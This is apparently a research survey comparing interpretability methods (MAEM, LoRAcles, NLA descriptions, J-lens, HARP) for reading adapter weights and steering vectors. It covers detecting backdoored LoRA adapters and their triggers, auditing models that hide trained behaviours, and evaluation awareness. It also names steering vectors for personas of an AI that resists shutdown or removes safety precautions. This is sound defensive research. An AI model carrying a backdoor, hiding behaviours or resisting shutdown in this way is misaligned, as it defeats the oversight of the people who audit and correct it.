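MAEM generated 16 short texts for each direction. A text counted as correct if it contained the trigger (for the read direction) or a payload word (for the write direction). For comparison, a search over 10 million passages found those that best matched the same direction.

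| Direction and target | MAEM, word triggers | MAEM, number triggers | Corpus search, word triggers | Corpus search, number triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write direction, payload | 85% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Read direction, trigger | 69% | 0% | 49% | 5% |

(The corpus figures for word triggers cover 16 of the 32 adapters.)

For the Norway adapter, the first text from the read direction was about Norwegian researchers, and the first from the write direction was about hate and rage. For 30 of the 32 word-triggered adapters, at least one of the 16 texts named the payload, and for 28, at least one named the trigger.

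The lower score may come from the payloads, which were narrower topics such as confidence intervals and a Kurt Vonnegut novel, since a numeric trigger shouldn't in itself make a payload harder to read. The score rose to 31% when a judge also accepted texts on the topic that didn't use the exact words. The trigger codes themselves never appeared. About a quarter of the texts from those read directions contained some number, and they tended to be about sums and running totals, so an investigator might suspect a numeric trigger but couldn't tell which number. Goel and colleagues' adapters, which ran inside the changed model, couldn't report such codes either.

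These figures also depend on choosing the right sign. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried both $a$ and $-a$ and kept whichever named the trigger more often, which requires knowing the trigger. With both signs counted, the 69% falls to 35%, almost exactly half, so nearly all the correct texts come from one sign. An investigator who didn't know the trigger would have one set of texts that mention Norway and another about something else, with no way to tell which to believe. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues instead chose the sign that best recovered the payload, the read directions named the trigger in only 43% of texts, even though $a$ and $b$ flip together and the sign of one should settle the sign of the other. The 85% for payloads is a best case for the same reason as the 69%.

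The write direction is also only an approximation here. These adapters change a matrix inside the MLP block, and the block multiplies each coordinate of $b$ by an input-dependent gate before sending the result to the residual stream. On trigger prompts, the adapter's actual change had an average cosine of 0.63 with the write direction computed from the weights. The approximation was still good enough in this case to identify the payload in 85% of texts, compared with 89% using the actual change.

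These readings don't require running the changed model, but MAEM is itself a fine-tuned copy of the 27-billion-parameter base model, and checking its texts requires running the base model. The check doesn't help with payloads, because the texts for write directions matched those directions no better than passages match random directions (a cosine of 0.066 against 0.065). For read directions, the best texts reached a cosine of about 0.23, well above chance.

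A read direction can also mislead by revealing the adapter's payload instead of its trigger. For word-triggered adapters, the texts from read directions named the payload 20% of the time. In an earlier batch, where every trigger appeared in the same sentence frame, the lighthouse adapter's read direction produced texts about volcanoes, its payload. The read directions in that batch revealed only 5 of 16 triggers.

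Adapters were harder to read when they mixed several behaviours. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained one rank-16 adapter on 17 behaviours, of which it learned seven. An earlier version of their reader recovered four of the seven triggers and two of the payloads from the adapter's singular directions.

### Components with no planted meaning

Most adapters aren't built to have a clear trigger and payload. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) examined an adapter trained on 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The adapter changes all seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, so even at rank 1 it has 448 pairs of directions. On three benchmarks, it closed 73% to 90% of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

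To interpret the components, Ward and colleagues ran the adapted model on its training data and recorded $a \cdot x$ for each component at each token. A language model then read the 64 contexts that activated each component most strongly, described what they had in common, and judged whether the component had one clear meaning. It judged that only 22% did, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. One component responds to the word "Wait", and another to the numbers that mark positions in molecule names.

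They then trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 values together, which gave about 2,000 features. The language model judged 62% of these to have one clear meaning. Many of the concepts therefore seem to involve several components at once, and someone reading the adapter one pair at a time would miss them. If an investigator can't clearly label most components even after seeing exactly what activates them, it seems unlikely that they could do so from the weights alone.

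The 22% may be too high, since the same language model wrote the descriptions and graded the clarity, and all the contexts came from one dataset. The figure also covers only what activates a component. Ward and colleagues tried to confirm the components' effects by steering, but the results were inconclusive. They often needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see any change, and at that strength the model kept writing "Wait".

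### Identifying an adapter without being able to describe it

Reading all the pieces together might reveal information that no single pair does. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tested this on adapters made from "skills", documents that tell a model how to handle a type of task. A separate network had converted each document into a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B, and they tried to recover the document from the adapter.

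These adapters are mostly alike, with an average cosine of 0.88 between the weight changes for two different skills. Subtracting the average of all the adapters left only 11.6% of the squared size, but that remainder was informative. Swadha and colleagues projected its write directions onto the vocabulary and took the top 40 words for each adapter. Of these, 73% appeared in the adapter's own document and 11% in other documents. Without the subtraction, the figures were 40% and 8%. Someone with a single adapter could try subtracting the average of other adapters for the same base model, though this might work less well if those adapters were trained differently.

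Using only the weights, a trained encoder picked the right skill document from 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. Swadha and colleagues also trained several systems to turn the weights into input for a language model that would write the document. The best of these stated 22.7% of the original's key instructions. It stated 22.5% when given another skill's adapter, so it was writing plausible skills while making almost no use of the weights. They estimate that the right adapter contributed about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of document, whereas naming one of their 11,000 training skills would take $\log_2 11{,}000 \approx 13.4$ bits. Returning the most similar training document scored 26.9%, higher than any of the systems that wrote from the weights alone.

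Running the adapter made a large difference. Small writers trained on top of the base model with its adapter attached stated 39% to 44% of the instructions, compared with under 2% with the wrong adapter. This worked only for adapters whose training had included the text of the document. For adapters trained only on answers that followed the document, the same writers recovered 1% to 2%. Those adapters had still learned something, since attaching them restored about half the benefit of having the document in the prompt.

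Swadha and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training an adapter to play a text-based household game with a hidden rule, which was to type "inventory" just before the winning move. Projecting the weight change onto the vocabulary ranked "inventory" first, but it did the same for an adapter without the rule, and it also ranked most of the game's other commands highly. They then ran the model and projected the change in its activations, after subtracting the average over three related adapters. At one layer, "inventory" ranked first for the adapter with the rule, and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. They chose that layer after seeing the results, but the difference is large.

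### LoRAcles

A learned map from weights to text can work better than Swadha and colleagues' results suggest. In *LoRAcles* (2026), De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues trained language models to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. To get training examples without labelling by hand, they trained many adapters on small sets of documents, then used the documents to write questions and answers. In one training example, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma.

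The model card *LoRAcle* describes a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B. For each of seven types of matrix in each of 48 layers, the method takes the 16 strongest singular directions on the side that faces the residual stream. These are read directions for matrices that take their input from the stream and write directions for matrices that send their output to it. The method inserts each of the resulting 5,376 vectors into the base model at its own placeholder token, using the same kind of rescaled addition as MAEM. It leaves out the matching directions on the other side of each matrix, so the reader model may have information about what a query matrix now responds to but not what it then produces. The published code also doesn't fix the signs of the directions, so the reader model has to learn to handle either sign.

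On 181 held-out adapters, the reader's average loss on the correct answer was 1.80 per token with the right weights, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's weights. Each token of the correct answer was therefore about 2.4 times as probable, on average, with the right weights as with another adapter's. Another adapter's weights raised the loss more than random vectors did, which suggests that the reader relies on the weights it is given.

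Swadha and colleagues had a similar number of training adapters and found almost no such difference. One likely reason is that a LoRAcle puts the directions back into the residual stream they came from, which the base model's layers can already process. Swadha and colleagues instead had to train a new encoder to translate the weights. Answering questions about documents is also easier than reproducing them.

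De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues report the best results so far with LoRAcles on AuditBench, whose models hide a trained behaviour. They also call LoRAcles the first tool with any real success at describing the triggers of semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of content. They found that scores rose smoothly as the number of training adapters increased to 100,000, but think the method may need changes to improve much further. LoRAcles can also describe some behaviours from the weights of full fine-tunes.

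The best results depend on how many attempts are counted. In *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder reports that a version built on Qwen3-14B gave at least one right answer in six for 48.2% of the AuditBench models, but a single answer was right only 13.1% of the time on average. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the point in training where the AuditBench score peaked. Grading also has to be strict, because comparing answers with loosely worded descriptions of the behaviours made the scores 1.3 to 2.5 times as high.

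The reader did considerably better when given more of the weight change. In a separate set of runs, at least one of its answers was right for 8.9% of models when it received one singular piece per matrix, and for 35.7% when it received 32. The method in the previous section often succeeds with only the largest piece, but it then runs the resulting model.

Progress was much less regular in a smaller scaling test, *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*. As the number of training adapters increased from 2,500 to 25,000, the average AuditBench score rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, with a dip in between. On a set of 20 models that tests whether a LoRAcle can name the trigger, the average fell from 15.0% to 6.2%. With so few models, this could be noise. The larger runs also had more training steps, so the number of adapters wasn't the only difference.

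LoRAcles are prone to inventing details. The Qwen3-Coder version usually gets the subject right but may attach a fact to the wrong name, much as NLA descriptions do. LoRAcles also tend to report only the most noticeable change, which De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues say limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes. If someone trained an adapter mostly on customer service conversations and added a few examples of something else, a LoRAcle would probably report the customer service training and miss the rest.

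### Flagging an adapter without naming its purpose

Telling that an adapter looks unusual is much easier than saying what it does. Backdoored adapters are a convenient test because researchers know which ones they tampered with. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarised each adapter with 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention matrices in a single layer. Of those five, two measure the overall size of the change, two measure how far it is concentrated in its largest piece, and one measures whether a few entries of the matrix are unusually large.

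For example, the largest singular value makes up 80% of the sum in a change with values 8, 1 and 1, but 40% in one with values 4, 3 and 3. A backdoor that links one phrase to one response is a simple rule, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected it to produce a more concentrated change.

A simple classifier trained on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters made no mistakes when tested on 50 of each. This held for all three model families, each with its own classifier. No single type of statistic worked as well. The best one in each family had an average AUROC of between 0.82 and 0.98.

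The test conditions were favourable to the classifier, however, because the training and test backdoors had the same two triggers, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who isn't trying to evade this detector. The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%, which would mean about 6,000 false alarms in a repository of 100,000 clean adapters.

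Such a flag doesn't describe the behaviour. The classifier would presumably flag an adapter whether its trigger produced an insult or a friendly greeting. It could also flag harmless adapters trained for one simple task, since many ordinary weight changes are concentrated in a few pieces too.

False alarms also matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a detector caught every backdoor but also flagged 20% of clean adapters, and one adapter in 100 had a backdoor. Among 10,000 adapters, it would flag 100 correctly and 1,980 wrongly, so fewer than one in 20 flags would be correct. An investigator would still have to run each flagged adapter, or read it by some other method, to find out what it does.

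## Which method names the purpose correctly most often?

We can't rank the methods by the success rates so far, because they come from tests with different vectors, models and judges. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared several methods on the same steering vectors. When the vectors came from contrasting texts, a judge identified the concept most often from the output of the two trained readers, MAEM and an NLA. The steered model's own output was about as informative as theirs for vectors trained toward a behaviour.

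### The same vectors, read five ways

All the vectors are for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. The first set has 334 vectors, each the difference between average activations on texts with and without a concept, such as plant viruses or calls to action. The second has 119 vectors for personas, such as a narcissist or an AI that resists shutdown. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained each of these so that adding it made the model more likely to write what the persona would say and less likely to write what it wouldn't.

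The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, saw eight texts from each method and picked the concept from ten candidates. For the J-lens, it saw a short summary of the top ten tokens instead.

| What the judge saw | Vectors from contrasting texts (334) | Trained persona vectors (119) |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM's texts | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens summary | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search (10 million tokens) | 61.4% | 51.3% |
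| The steered model's output | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Control: labelled texts with the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Control: untrained model given the vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Control: MAEM's texts for another vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

The last control falls below the 10% expected from guessing because the judge usually picked the other vector's concept, as it should. MAEM and the NLA are too close to separate in either set, but both clearly beat the J-lens and corpus search. MAEM needed less text than the NLA, whose descriptions averaged 194 tokens. One MAEM passage, averaging 49 tokens, was enough to identify the concept in 93.7% of the first set.

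### Why the ranking changes

The steered model's score is nearly the same on both sets, while every other method scores 7 to 14 points lower on the persona vectors. One likely reason is how the vectors were made. A difference of averages points toward the texts it was computed from, and MAEM and corpus search both look for matching texts. The persona vectors were trained for their effect on what the model writes, so the steered output is closer to the answer key.

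The candidate answers also changed, so the vectors may not fully explain the difference. In the first set, the nine wrong answers were other concepts of the same genre. In the second, the candidates were positive and negative versions of five behaviours, so a method could get the topic right but the attitude wrong. For example, for a persona that wants to remove safety precautions, the J-lens gave "freedom" and "restrictions", and the judge concluded that the persona endorsed oversight.

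The steering test was also a weak version of a behavioural sweep, because the model wrote from an empty prompt and the judge had no unsteered text for comparison. On the other hand, De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose the strength after seeing the judge's scores, which someone with an unlabelled vector couldn't do. Halving the strength lowered the scores to 75.1% and 64.7%. Doubling it raised the first to 88.9% and lowered the second to 79.1%.

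### What these figures overstate

Lucky guesses inflate the scores only slightly. If a method makes the answer clear for a share $k$ of the vectors and the judge guesses the rest, the score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{10}$$

The J-lens score of 85.3% then gives a $k$ of 83.7%. A bigger problem is that recognising an answer on a list is much easier than producing it. For the calls-to-action vector, one NLA description mentioned call-to-action phrases "related to Dostoevsky and crypto imagery". The judge still picked the right concept, so the false details did not lower the score. For the persona that wants to remove safety precautions, the NLA described an article on numerology and optimisation theory that discussed maximising human happiness and freedom. The judge was right in all eight trials with that vector, but few people reading the description without a list would have thought of safety precautions.

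Each vector was also built to represent one named concept. A vector from an unknown source may combine several concepts, or have an effect that no short phrase describes. The 334 concepts are the easier part of a 500-concept benchmark. The rest concern code and mathematics, and including them lowers MAEM to 85.0% and the NLA to 83.0%. On the 38 mathematics concepts, MAEM scored 42.1%. The judge scored 50.0% on these even with correctly labelled texts, so part of the difficulty is telling the candidates apart.

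Repeating a method doesn't necessarily correct its mistakes. MAEM got all eight trials right for 93 of the 119 persona vectors but averaged only about 25% on the other 26. An investigator who drew more texts for one of those 26 vectors would mostly see the same wrong theme again.

These results all come from one layer of one model, for which trained readers already existed. Someone with a vector for another model might have to train a reader first.

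### Naming a concept without a list

De Schamphelaere and colleagues also ran a free-naming test, but on ordinary activations rather than steering vectors. In the association set, each passage implies a target concept without stating it. One describes a woman who keeps a ration book after letters stop coming, and the target is "war". In the multi-hop set, the target is an unstated step in a question, such as "bear" in a question about the state flag showing a mammal whose name rhymes with "chair". A method succeeded if the target word appeared in any of its eight outputs or, for the J-lens, among the listed tokens.

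| Method | Association (102) | Multi-hop (92) |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| MAEM | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| J-lens, layer 42 | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| J-lens, eight layers from 36 to 50 | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| Corpus search | 8.8% | 31.5% |
| Patchscopes | 2.9% | 19.6% |

The NLA clearly leads, and its longer descriptions don't fully explain the lead. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues cut its descriptions to 64 tokens, it still scored 45.1% and 67.4%. With a judge that accepted other wordings, the NLA and MAEM scored about the same on association, but the NLA still led on multi-hop. The NLA had trained only on activations, which may have helped it in this test.

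These scores suggest that a method can pick the right answer from ten options 85% of the time and still rarely produce the right word. For the passage about war, the J-lens gave "grieving", "mourn" and "silence", which would be enough to pick "war" from most lists. The scores don't measure how often the methods would name a steering vector's purpose without a list, since both the task and the kind of target changed.

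The activation check that makes MAEM's texts verifiable didn't help with these errors. On a question about the capital of the largest island nation, seven of MAEM's eight texts named Indonesia, while the NLA's named Australia or New Zealand. Both methods' texts matched the activation about equally well, because the match came from the word "at" near the end of the question. On a question about Brazil, MAEM got the country wrong instead, usually writing "Jamaica".

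### Contrastive probing and the other comparisons

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared contrastive probing with these methods at naming steering vectors. Such a test would be awkward to design because another method would have to suggest the candidate concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probing can only find concepts that someone was already looking for.

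The closest test is in *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026). Their system, HARP, gives a language model agent a database of 26 million activations from ordinary text. The agent retrieves the texts whose activations are most similar to the target, guesses a theme, builds a direction for that theme and subtracts it from the target. It then searches again with the remainder. The agent can also write its own contrasting sentences, so HARP is a form of contrastive probing with an automatic source of guesses. Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle and an SAE on Gemma-2-9B.

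| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related texts only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Finding a Taboo model's secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Finding the user's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

Only the secret-word task requires an open-ended name, and HARP used a single search with no contrasting sentences for it. The scores also include related guesses, such as "music" for "song". In the detection and gender tasks, the agent knew which property to look for. These results support contrastive probing as a way to test a guess and show that simple retrieval can come close to a trained reader. HARP did poorly on summaries of US bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to the database, so its performance also depends on the choice of texts.

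Two other comparisons are less encouraging. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, applied contrastive probes, the J-lens and activation oracles to one hidden state, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and none detected it reliably. In the output test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, descriptions of features in Gemma-2's residual stream led the judge to the right steered texts 56.5% of the time when they came from vocabulary projection and 49.2% when they came from activating texts, compared with 33% for guessing. (Sheshadri and colleagues ranked tools on whole fine-tuned models, which is a different problem.)

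### Labelling a direction from three kinds of evidence

Researchers often combine methods to label a direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether Gemma3-27B can detect a steering vector added to its activations. The experiments used 500 vectors for concepts such as bread and justice. The researchers extracted three unlabelled, perpendicular directions from the vectors that the model detected most often.

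Each direction was labelled from its vocabulary projection, the concepts furthest along it, and the replies that steering with it produced. One direction was labelled "concrete versus abstract". Its top tokens included "Definitions" and "Theory", and the concepts at that end included probability and causality, while eagles and beetles were at the other end. Steering one way made replies more philosophical, and steering the other way produced talk of "adorable creatures".

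The first two kinds of evidence overlap because the direction was computed from the concept vectors. Steering is the more independent check, but the label summarises the steered replies and doesn't predict new ones.

Another direction in the same work shows why it helps to keep different kinds of evidence separate. Its top tokens included "facts" and "knowledge", and its bottom tokens included "confused" and "ambiguous". Scientific abstracts and legal documents scored high on it, while opinion pieces and marketing copy scored low. These results suggest that the direction represents factual content. But steering with it made replies more assertive and enthusiastic, and less cautious. Marketing copy is usually assertive and enthusiastic too, yet it scored low, so the texts that activate the direction don't quite match the style it produces, and a good label would describe both.

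### Working through one unknown vector

Suppose someone has an unlabelled vector for layer 20 of a 40-layer model. The results below are invented to show how the checks fit together.

The investigator starts with vocabulary projection. The top tokens are "grams", "minutes" and "tablespoon", and the bottom ones are "somehow" and "roughly". The investigator then runs a corpus search. Most of the top passages are recipes in web text, but laboratory protocols in scientific papers. Passages for random directions match much less closely, so the theme is worth pursuing. A trained reader then writes ten descriptions, of which eight mention cooking and one names a French pastry chef.

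The investigator's best guess so far is "cooking". When the investigator steers the model and asks for a weekend plan in Lisbon, the reply gives every activity a start time and every walk a distance in metres, but mentions food no more than usual. Random vectors that disrupt the model equally don't add these times and distances. The second guess is therefore "exact quantities".

The investigator keeps both guesses and looks for a test that distinguishes them, rather than asking a language model to merge these findings into one description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried merging descriptions of SAE features, and it worked worse than giving the model all the raw evidence at once or listing the separate descriptions.

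Contrastive probing can now help, because there is something specific to test. The investigator collects four kinds of text and averages their projections onto the vector:

| | With measurements | Without measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Other subjects | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Measurements add 2.7 and cooking adds 0.4. The investigator can also use HARP's subtraction step to remove a cooking direction from the vector. That direction should be built from texts without measurements, or the subtraction will remove the quantities too. If the remainder still makes the model give exact times, the effect doesn't depend on the cooking part. The remainder is shorter than the original vector, so the investigator should also test it scaled up to the original length before concluding that an effect has gone.

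The last step is to write down predictions and test them on new prompts. Here, the predictions are that replies about travel, exercise and gardening will contain more exact quantities but won't mention food more often, and that reversing the vector will make replies vaguer. The reversal is worth testing separately because it can fail. A few prompts should ask for a choice between labelled options, and the labels should vary. Gao and colleagues found in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* that the main component of their vectors had an effect of 3.04 when the options were A, B and C, but only 0.27 when they were 1, 2 and 3.

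For each of 40 new prompts, a blinded judge reads one of the two descriptions and picks which of two replies it fits better. The model writes one reply with the unknown vector applied and the other with an equally disruptive random vector. With "adds exact quantities", the judge picks correctly 34 times, and a guesser would do at least that well about once in 240,000 attempts. With "about cooking", the judge is correct 21 times, which a guesser would match or beat 44% of the time. If both descriptions had succeeded, this test could not have shown which was better.

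The final label is that the vector adds exact quantities to plans and instructions when applied at layer 20 at the strengths tested. The investigator might add that the vector was probably built from recipes or similar procedures, but the tests on new prompts don't support that part.

### When the methods disagree

A disagreement can be informative, because the methods measure different things.

| Disagreement | Likely explanation | What to try next |
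|---|---|---|
| The projection is unreadable, but steering has a clear effect | Later layers produce the effect | Project the change in activations several layers later |
| The activating texts share a theme, but steering does nothing | The direction detects something without causing it, or the strength or layer is wrong | Sweep strengths and layers |
| Texts and steering both give clear but different themes | The direction has different input and output roles | Report both, then steer on texts that already activate it |
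| Two collections of text give different themes | The themes share a broader property, or the match is accidental | Vary one property at a time, and compare random directions |
| Two methods agree on the topic but not the attitude | One of them doesn't capture the sign | Steer in both directions |
| Steering works on some prompts and reverses on others | The effect depends on context | Group the exceptions and look for what they share |
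| Only the trained reader mentions a detail | The reader invented it, or the model doesn't express it | Test the detail on its own |

SAE features and vocabulary projection can also conflict. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a vector trained to help Gemma report added concepts. The vector's strongest SAE features were about function words and punctuation, while its projection a few layers later produced "YES". Both results could be correct, because the SAE ranking shows which features the vector changes most, while the projection shows which tokens it favours. A large change in a feature may have little influence on the output.

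When a trained reader's description differs from the other methods' results, it may still be partly right. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends sorting such claims by reliability instead of trusting them all equally. In the invented example, the reader's mention of cooking fits the texts that activate the vector but not the vector's effect, and no other evidence supports its mention of a pastry chef.

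Agreement between methods can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that vocabulary projection predicted which concepts vectors could steer, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Its explanation is that a vector can steer toward a word only if it favours that word in the projection. So when projection and steering both point to the same word, they may be measuring much the same thing. MAEM and the NLA both started as copies of the model under study, so they may also share mistakes.
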